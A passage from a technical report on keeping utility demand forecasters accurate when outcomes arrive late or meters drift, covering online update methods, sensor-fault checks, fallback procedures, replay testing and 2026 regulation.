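The best forgetting factor λ depends on the dataset and the delay, so Fentazi and colleagues ran six RLS filters at once, with λ from 0.99 to 1, alongside the frozen forecaster. The table compares two ways of combining the forecasts, using whichever has had the smallest error so far or taking the median of all seven, with a linear network (DLinear) as the frozen forecaster.

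| Method | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen forecaster | 1.289 | 1.534 | 1.412 | 86.10 | 1.396 |
| Best single filter, chosen in hindsight | 1.167 | 0.559 | 0.650 | 5.660 | 0.592 |
| Filter with the smallest past error | 2.750 | 0.708 | 10.52 | 5.461 | 0.628 |
| Median of all seven | 1.172 | 0.557 | 0.805 | 6.036 | 0.596 |

Choosing a filter by its past errors fails because those errors are known only after a delay. A filter with a short memory often does best in calm periods, so this method selects it. When conditions change and its forecasts go wrong, a utility forecasting a day ahead would issue 24 more hourly forecasts from that filter before the first of those errors was known. Giving more weight to recent errors hardly helped, since even the newest known error came from a forecast made a full delay earlier.

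Taking the median of the forecasts guards against a bad one without using outcomes. If six forecasts lie between 8,985 and 9,020 MW and a failing filter gives 14,000 MW, the median stays within the range of the six from the first hour. On the electricity data, where the fastest filter was best throughout, choosing a forecast by past error was about 10% better than taking the median.

The median can also be wrong, because four wrong forecasts out of seven can determine it. On ETTh2 at long delays, the six updated filters determined the median when the frozen network was right.

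### Anticipating drift before the outcomes arrive

Some methods avoid the delay by estimating the change from the inputs, which are current. Zhao and Shen's method, Proceed, works in four steps:

1. Update the network on the newest forecast whose outcomes are all known.
2. Encode that older example and the current input history as two short lists of numbers, and subtract one from the other. The difference is an estimate of the drift since the last usable outcome.
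3. Convert the difference into factors that scale the network's weights, using a small second network.
4. Forecast with the scaled weights.

Zhao and Shen train the second network on many artificial drifts, which they create by shuffling past data. Across five datasets, Proceed reduced the forecasters' average error by 21.9% and outperformed earlier online methods by 10.9% on average.

*Unmix Drift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2027; released in November 2026) refines the second step. It splits each encoded input into two learned components, compares them separately, and gives more weight to the one that has changed more. Its squared error was lower than Proceed's in 44 of 45 combinations of network, dataset and horizon, by 2.7% on average and 12.0% at most. The table gives the paper's results for PatchTST at 24 steps, with outcomes made available only once observed.

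| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0.549 | 2.880 | 0.746 | 4.207 | 0.378 |
| Plain gradient updates | 0.455 | 2.092 | 0.735 | 4.143 | 0.376 |
| Proceed | 0.429 | 1.977 | 0.729 | 3.935 | 0.339 |
| Unmix Drift | 0.423 | 1.858 | 0.727 | 3.917 | 0.334 |

Unlike any of the audited adapters, both anticipating methods and plain gradient updates to the whole network improved on the original network on all five datasets. But the results do not include naive forecasts. In the audit, repeating the last value gave an error of 1.120 on ETTh2 at the same horizon, well below every result in that column. The two studies scale errors by slightly different training periods, so this comparison is rough.

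Anticipation can also increase error at long horizons. For 96-hour forecasts on ETTh2, Proceed's error was 6.83, compared with 6.18 without updates and 5.77 with plain gradient updates. Both anticipating methods took 1.6 to 2.6 times as long per step as plain updates, but still under 60 milliseconds.

A sensor fault in the input history changes the inputs just as real drift does. Proceed and Unmix Drift would rescale the forecasting network before any outcome is available to check the change against, and DynaTTA would make larger updates. No published test of these methods uses faulty sensors.

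### Learning a meter's fault

The methods above all assume that the recorded outcome is correct. If the demand meter starts to read too high by b, an output corrector learns to add b to the forecast, which then matches the meter's readings instead of actual demand.

Suppose b is 50 MW. What the forecaster does with the faulty readings in its input history affects only how much is left for the corrector to learn:

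| Forecaster | Shift from its own inputs | Shift added by the corrector | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only weather and calendar | 0 MW | 50 MW | 50 MW |
| Passes on 80% of an offset | 40 MW | 10 MW | 50 MW |
| Normalises each window by its mean | 50 MW | 0 MW | 50 MW |

The first forecaster was correct until the corrector changed it. As the corrector learns, the measured bias falls from 50 MW at the start of the fault towards zero, so the utility's accuracy report shows an improvement while the forecasts get worse. At the surplus cost of $50 per megawatt-hour assumed earlier, the unneeded 50 MW costs $2,500 an hour.

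The corrector helps when the fault is in a covariate. If a drifting thermometer makes the load forecast 100 MW too high, the corrector learns to subtract 100 MW, because the demand meter is still accurate. Once a technician replaces the thermometer, the forecast is 100 MW too low, and at λ = 0.99 the corrector needs about 69 hourly outcomes to remove half of that error. Resetting the correction at the time of the repair avoids the delay.

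Updating therefore helps when the inputs are faulty but makes forecasts worse when the meter that supplies the outcomes is faulty. Fentazi and colleagues tested late outcomes but not wrong ones, so the effect sizes given here are calculated from the update rules, not from field data.

### Guards on updating

Limiting the size of each update protects against sudden faults. Suppose the demand meter freezes at 12,000 MW while true demand is 8,000 MW. With λ = 0.99, a corrector moves by about 234 MW in six hours. If the utility limits the error used in each update to 300 MW, the corrector moves by only 18 MW. A slow 50 MW drift stays under that limit, so the limit does not reduce its effect on the corrector.

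A cap on the total correction stops drift, but it also blocks real changes. A cap of 100 MW would contain most meter faults, but the unadjusted French forecasts were wrong by about 3,000 MW in the first month of lockdown. Someone therefore needs to be able to lift the cap after checking that a change is real.

Liang and colleagues limit each adapter to changing any value of the forecast by at most a fixed amount. Their system combines several adapted forecasts with the original and does not change any parameters during operation. It improved on the frozen network in 420 of 432 settings, with an average error 6.4% lower. The limit is less reliable for adapters that alter the input, because a small change in the input can cause a large change in the network's output.

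A utility can compare the updated forecaster with a frozen copy, but the copy must not depend on the meter being checked. A copy that uses only weather and calendar data will do, even if it is less accurate from day to day. If the gap between the two forecasts grows in one direction for weeks, either demand or the meter has changed, and someone should find out which.

Blending in the frozen copy automatically gives less protection. ELF-mix sets its weights by comparing forecasts with recorded outcomes, so a drifted meter would shift weight towards the model that has learned the drift. The filters in the RLS bank learn an offset at different speeds, and their median follows the fourth fastest of the seven, whose forgetting factor λ is 0.9995. If each filter corrected only an offset, the median would include about 30% of a constant meter error after a month of hourly outcomes and 99% after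 a year. The bank therefore only delays the fault's effect on the forecast, which gives the utility time to find it.

Once a cross-check or an alarm of the kind described in the next section puts a meter under suspicion, the utility can hold the updates:

1. Stop updating from that meter, but keep storing its readings and the forecasts.
2. Restore the weights saved before the suspected start of the fault, since the corrector may have been learning it for weeks.
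3. If the meter was faulty, correct or delete its readings and rerun the updates on what remains.
4. If demand really changed, rerun the updates on the stored readings and raise Q for one step, as Obst and colleagues did for the lockdown.

A Kalman filter adjusts for the pause automatically if it keeps adding Q at each skipped step. In the earlier example with a gain of 0.095, a pause of ten outcomes raises the gain on the next reading to 0.17, so the filter catches up faster.

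Holding updates after a false alarm makes forecasts less accurate. In the first month of the French lockdown, the GAM without updates had a MAPE of 4.83%, compared with 2.73% for the reset filter. A utility that had mistaken the fall in demand for a meter fault and held updates would have had an error about two percentage points higher for as long as the hold lasted. The hold should therefore last no longer than it takes to compare the meter with a second measurement.

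## Finding faulty sensors and falling back safely

Write a sensor reading as y = x + b, where x is the true value and b is the sensor's error. That is one equation with two unknowns. If y rises by 50 MW, either demand or the error may have risen, and no analysis of y alone can settle which. A second measurement can help. If another meter on the same line reads y₂ = x + b₂, then

y − y₂ = b − b₂

Subtracting the readings of two meters that measure the same quantity cancels the true value, so the difference stays constant when demand grows and changes when one meter drifts. The difference doesn't show which meter drifted, so the utility needs a third meter or a technician to find out. An error that both meters share also cancels, so it doesn't change the difference.

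Few lines have a second meter, so utilities also check sensors by balancing readings across several meters, calibrating against a reference, and modelling how a sensor normally behaves.

### Checking feeder meters against the substation total

Suppose a substation supplies about 100 MW through five feeders, the lines that run out to customers. One meter measures the total T, and each feeder has its own meter. The balance is

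r = T − (F₁ + F₂ + F₃ + F₄ + F₅)

after subtracting the usual losses between the meters. If the substation meter has random errors of 0.3 MW and each feeder meter 0.2 MW, r has a standard deviation of about 0.54 MW.

Now the meter on feeder 3, which carries 20 MW, starts to read 2.5% low. The balance rises by 0.5 MW, which is too small to notice in a single hour. If the hourly errors are independent, averaging over a day reduces the noise to about 0.11 MW, and the 0.5 MW rise becomes easy to see. If demand on feeder 3 really falls by 0.5 MW, the substation total falls by the same amount and the balance doesn't change.

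A balance of +0.5 MW could come from a low reading on any feeder or a high reading at the substation. If the cause is a scale error, the balance grows with the flow through the faulty meter. For example, if feeder 3's meter reads 2.5% low, the balance is about 0.25 MW at night, when the feeder carries 10 MW, and 0.75 MW at a 30 MW peak. Comparing the balance with each feeder's daily pattern can therefore identify the faulty meter, provided the patterns differ. This does not work for a constant offset, which does not change with the flow.

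Several faults escape the check, and one harmless delay sets it off:

| What happens | Change in the balance |
|---|---|
| Feeder 3 reads 0.5 MW low | +0.5 MW |
| Feeder 3 reads 0.5 MW low and feeder 4 reads 0.5 MW high | None |
| A software change makes all six meters read 1% high | None |
| The link fails and all six readings freeze together | None |
| Feeder 3 has no meter and the database calculates its flow by subtraction | Always zero, whatever the other meters do |
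| The total arrives five minutes late while demand rises by 12 MW an hour | −1 MW, with no faulty meter |

A deliberate attack can also leave the balance intact if it alters every reading consistently. *Descriptive Analytics Based Anomaly Detection for Cybersecure Load Forecasting* (Yue, Hong and Wang, 2019) presents methods for finding long runs of false data before they reach a load forecast, because a coordinated attack can defeat ordinary outlier detection. Hong also called data quality a big challenge in forecasting practice that academic work underestimates.

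Balances are harder to interpret in water and gas networks. In a water district, a leak raises the balance, and so does a customer meter that reads too low. In a gas network, the balance has to include the change in the gas stored in the pipes, which engineers estimate from pressure readings, so a faulty pressure gauge can look like a faulty flow meter.

### Contamination or a drifting chlorine sensor

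Water utilities add chlorine as a disinfectant, and many contaminants react with it. A fall in the chlorine reading may therefore mean contamination or a sensor that has lost sensitivity. Li, Malialis and colleagues (2025), in *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift*, tried to separate the two with a small neural network at each sensor:

1. Train the network on six months of normal readings to compress the last ten readings into a short code and rebuild them from it.
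2. Report contamination if the rebuilding error exceeds a limit, which is the largest error in the latest training data plus one standard deviation.
3. Measure the distance between the codes of the latest 200 readings and those of 200 normal ones.
4. If the distance lies between a lower and an upper threshold, treat the change as sensor drift, collect 500 readings and retrain the network on them. Above the upper threshold, treat it as contamination and do not retrain.

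The two thresholds thus apply to the codes, while the contamination alarm uses the rebuilding error.

The researchers simulated two water networks, one with 32 nodes (pipe junctions) and a larger one with 113 demand points. Each test covered six months in half-hour steps, with arsenite entering the water during two ten-day periods. From about the third month, two sensors read 2% low. The researchers call this an offset and a form of concept drift, but this report treats it as a scale error and therefore as measurement drift.

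Combining the alarms with the direction of flow narrowed the source to two to five nodes in four tests. The method missed contamination 7 to 34 times and raised 122 to 266 false alarms. If those counts are half-hour steps, the false alarms total about 2.5 to 5.5 days in six months. Li and colleagues think sensor drift probably caused many of the false alarms. An older method with a similar network did about as well in the smaller system but poorly in the larger one.

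The test was fairly easy in one respect. A 2% error on 0.7 mg/L of chlorine is 0.014 mg/L, far smaller than the effect of up to 1 mg/L of arsenite, so size alone could distinguish sensor error from contamination. A badly fouled sensor that read 30% low might exceed the upper threshold and look like contamination. A small, steady contamination might fall between the thresholds, and the network would then learn it as normal. The researchers chose the thresholds separately for each scenario by experiment, whereas a utility has to set them before it knows what will happen.

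Comparing neighbouring sensors is a better way to tell contamination from a sensor fault. Contaminated water flows on to the next sensor downstream, so if one sensor raises an alarm and the next detects nothing after the water has had time to reach it, a fault in the first sensor is the more likely cause. The study used flow direction only to locate the source of the contamination.

Retraining the detector also leaves the drifted sensor's readings uncorrected. It stops the alarms, but a water quality forecaster that uses the sensor still receives values that are 2% low.

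### Correcting drift and scheduling recalibration

A reference calibration gives the most direct evidence about b, but only at the moment the technician makes it. Hurst and colleagues estimated how dissolved-oxygen sensors drift between calibrations, each of which measures a sensor's baseline and sensitivity. They used Gaussian process regression to fit one smooth curve to the past baselines and another to the past sensitivities, giving less weight to uncertain calibrations. To correct a reading, they subtracted the estimated baseline and divided by the estimated sensitivity.

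Four sensors sat in a tank for 406 hours while air and nitrogen were bubbled through the water in turn, swinging the oxygen level between full and zero. The test compared the method with the usual practice of keeping the last calibration until the next one. The table shows the method's average squared error divided by the error under that practice, so 1 means no gain.

| Sensor | Correcting old data, with later calibrations available | Correcting live data |
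|---|---|---|
| 1 (strong drift) | 0.09 | about 0.70 |
| 2 (noisy) | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 3 (stable) | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| 4 (stable) | 0.73 | 0.98 |

With old data, the method can interpolate between the calibrations before and after a reading. With live data it has to extrapolate, and it gave no improvement on three of the four sensors. Correcting the training archive will therefore probably help a utility more than correcting the live feed.

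The second part of the work covers which sensors to calibrate. A crew that can make a fixed number of visits should make more of them to the sensors whose drift is least certain. The program sets a minimum visit frequency for every sensor and divides the remaining visits in proportion to each sensor's uncertainty. Suppose four sensors each get a visit every 40 hours on average, with at most 100 hours between visits to any one sensor. If one sensor accounts for 55% of the uncertainty and the others for 15% each, the first gets a visit about every 23 hours and the others about every 53 hours, with the same total number of visits.

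In the tank, this schedule lowered the average squared error by 11.4% compared with equal intervals. When the average interval was 40 hours, it cut the typical error of the worst sensor by up to 44%, while the errors of the two stable sensors rose only slightly. When the average interval was 10 hours, it increased the overall error, mostly because of the noisy sensor. The test lasted 17 days at a constant temperature, so these gains may differ in size at a treatment plant whose sensors go weeks between visits.

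### When the forecast depends on the sensor it checks

A forecaster can also serve as the model of normal behaviour. If a reading is far from what the model predicted, either the sensor or the world has done something unusual. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, built such a detector from pretrained forecasters, which need no local training:

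1. Keep the forecasts of each reading made 1 to 15 steps earlier.
2. When the reading arrives, calculate the error of each forecast.
3. Convert each error into a p-value, which is roughly the share of past errors that were at least as large. With 99 equally weighted past errors, an error larger than all of them gets 1/100.
4. Take the median of the 15 p-values and raise an alarm if it is below a chosen threshold.

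After every ten readings, the method also adjusts the weights on past errors so that recent p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they would be if nothing were wrong.

The researchers tested it on seven public collections of records, including server metrics and spacecraft telemetry. The table gives the results with forecasts from Chronos-Bolt, an earlier model in the same family as Chronos-2. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of anomalies found. The version used here counts a whole anomaly as found if at least one of its readings triggers an alarm. Average precision does not make this adjustment.

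| Method | F1 score | False alarm rate | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights adjusted online | 0.912 | 7.7% | 0.355 |
| Fixed conformal thresholds | 0.863 | 11.1% | 0.310 |
| Errors assumed normal | 0.716 | 12.3% | 0.265 |

The researchers chose the alarm thresholds behind the first two columns with hindsight, so a live system would do worse.

The main weakness in detecting sensor faults is that each forecast is computed from the signal it checks. Suppose a meter jumps by 50 MW and stays there, and the forecaster repeats the latest reading. At the first faulty reading, all 15 forecasts are 50 MW off. Eight readings later, or eight hours with hourly data, eight of the 15 forecasts include the jump, so the median error is small and the alarm stops. A slow drift never produces a large error. A frozen meter looks normal once the frozen value fills the forecaster's history, because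 the forecasts then match the readings exactly.

Adjusting the weights adds to the problem because lasting errors then count as normal. Martinez Gil and colleagues present this as an advantage because it reduces alarms. This helps an engineer who needs to hear about a change only once, but forecasts still need protection from the errors after the alarm stops.

Predicting a sensor's readings from other measurements can reveal a fault. *Data Quality Audit and Bivariate Temperature–Humidity Analysis of a Long-Term LoRaWAN Network* (Sow, 2026) did this with two years of readings from sensors on a tower in Grenoble, France. A small neural network predicted humidity from temperature, time of day and day of the year, with a typical error of 10.5 percentage points. A reading counted as a sign of drift if it missed the prediction by more than three times that error, or about 32 points. This threshold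 is so loose that a sensor that slowly drifted 10 points would seldom cross it. Averaging the errors over a month would reveal such a shift much sooner.

### A fallback order

Once a reading is in doubt, the utility needs a response that it has settled in advance. Mild responses should come first:

1. Use the reading as long as it is recent, its quality flag is good, its value is physically possible and the balance closes.
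2. Replace it if it is missing, too old, frozen while its neighbours move, or at odds with the balance. In the feeder example, the substation total minus the other four feeders gives feeder 3 with a random error of 0.5 MW instead of 0.2 MW, so a false alarm costs very little. If there is no second measurement, the utility has to fill the gap from past data.
3. Drop the channel if the utility has no trustworthy replacement. This works only with a forecaster that has learned to do without it. The cost of a false alarm is the accuracy that the channel would have added. In the New England load benchmark by Kaljevic and colleagues, losing all future weather inputs added 234 MW to the average error of fine-tuned Chronos-2.
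4. Switch to a simpler forecast if the suspect channel is the demand history itself, or if several channels fail together. A forecast from weather and calendar alone does not depend on the demand meter. If its average error is 3.5% of a 10,000 MW load and the main forecaster's is 2%, a false alarm adds 150 MW to the average error.
5. Widen reserves as soon as the forecast relies on replaced or missing inputs, with an interval calibrated for that condition. If the standard deviation of the errors rises from 300 to 450 MW, planning for the 95% level takes about 247 MW more. At the surplus cost of $50 per megawatt-hour assumed earlier, a false alarm costs about $12,000 an hour.
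6. Tell the operator what has changed and why. A log entry is enough for a replaced reading, but a simpler forecast or a larger reserve deserves an alarm. False alarms here use up attention. A perfectly calibrated 1% threshold on 500 hourly meters gives 120 false alarms a day, and operators will soon ignore them.

The harm from a false alarm affects how sure the utility should be before it drops inputs. In the New England benchmark, dropping good weather inputs raises the forecast error by 234 MW, while keeping inputs at the highest noise level gives an error 522 MW larger than dropping them. Dropping the inputs lowers the expected error if the probability that they are that noisy exceeds 234 / (234 + 522), or about 31%.

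A single alarm may be weak evidence that a sensor is faulty. Suppose the inputs are faulty in 1% of hours, and a detector catches 90% of the faults with a false alarm rate of 7.7%. Only about 11% of its alarms are then real. If an independent check with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, the probability of a real fault rises to about 58%. It therefore makes sense to require two different kinds of evidence before dropping a channel, but much less evidence is needed to replace a reading with a good second measurement.

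The program should restore a channel it has dropped only after the channel has passed every check for several hours. If one good reading is enough, a loose connection will make the forecast jump back and forth. When the suspect meter also supplies the outcomes used to update the model, the utility should pause updates until someone has checked the meter.

### Testing on recorded faults

A utility can test the checks, the fallback order and the forecaster together by replaying its own history:

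1. Rebuild the data as they arrived, with arrival times, flags and gaps. The cleaned archive hides most of the faults.
2. List the known faults from maintenance, calibration and outage records, with their start and end times.
3. Run the system through each fault in time order, using only what had arrived by each hour.
4. Compare the forecasts with the best available record of true values, such as billing meters, and convert the errors into money.
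5. Do the same for periods with no faults and for periods of real change, such as the 2020 lockdowns, and count the false alarms.

The first step often reveals something unexpected. In the project that Sow examined, the documentation mentioned carbon dioxide monitoring, but none of the 421,937 recorded messages contained a carbon dioxide reading. Only one of the five devices reported pressure, and it did not transmit in step with the others. An early version of the program kept only messages with all four expected quantities, so it rejected every message, including those with valid temperature and humidity readings. Counting what each device sent on each channel exposed the problem.

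The replay should measure whether the system finds each fault and how long that takes. The 50 MW meter error that cost $2,500 an hour in the earlier example would cost about $180,000 if the utility found it after three days and $1.8 million if it took thirty.

Recorded faults are realistic but few. AEMO's review covered 18 SCADA failures in nearly three years. A system that handled all 18 correctly could still fail in up to 15% of such events, at 95% confidence. The records also leave out faults that nobody noticed, and slow drift is especially likely to go unnoticed. Simulated faults fill these gaps because the utility can add an offset of any size to any channel at any time and knows exactly when it began.

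The utility should set its thresholds on some fault events and test them on others. If it split the data by hour instead, nearly identical hours from the same outage could end up in both sets. As a final trial, it can run the new system alongside the existing one for a season without acting on the new system's output.

### Practice and rules in 2026

US utilities already use AI to find failing equipment. T&D World's *Deloitte* reports that in an April 2026 survey of executives at 60 investor-owned utilities, the most mature uses were inspections, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management. These systems look for faults in the grid itself, and they depend on sensor data as much as forecasts do. EPRI Journal's *Why Data Readiness is One of Utilities’ Most Urgent AI Challenges* (2026), from the power industry's research institute, ranks the quality of that data near the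 top of the sector's problems.

Records of what the systems did appear to be weaker still. In Wilden (2026), *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, an expert says that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read", what it did or why. That is one person's opinion, with no survey behind it. But without the readings as the forecaster received them, a utility cannot replay a fault or tell whether the model or the meter caused it.

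A log of sensor readings takes little storage. Each reading's value, measurement time and arrival time take up about 24 bytes, so 1,000 hourly channels need roughly 210 megabytes a year. The log also needs to include the model version, any replaced values, the fallback step in use and the forecast itself.

New York's audit may show how common such records are. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that the Public Service Commission issued its September order out of concern about growing dependency on AI. The order's definition of an AI system includes any machine-based system that makes predictions influencing real environments, which appears to cover learned demand forecasters. The utilities' inventories were due by 16 November 2026. According to Utility Dive, the commission will judge the utilities' procedures against commonly accepted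 frameworks for governing AI. The order calls for disclosure but does not set a standard for sensor data.

NERC's reliability standard on real-time monitoring, TOP-010, requires transmission operators and balancing authorities to have criteria for judging the quality of real-time data, a way to show that quality to the operator, and a procedure for getting problems fixed. Like *Balancing Authority Control*, it does not cover the forecasting archive.

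Guidance on AI itself is more general. *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* (Wills) summarises the US cybersecurity agency's four principles for AI in industrial control systems, which begin with understanding the technology and considering whether to use it. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning as giving recommendations to operators, who make the decisions.

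The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. Providers must manage risks, use training data that are as free of errors as possible, and build in automatic logging and human oversight. They must also make the system resilient to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. If the system keeps learning in use, they must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its inputs. Organisations that use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months.

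An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Many forecasting systems probably won't fall under the high-risk rules. The Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example. That description probably covers a program that detects contamination in drinking water, but not a day-ahead demand forecast used for buying fuel.
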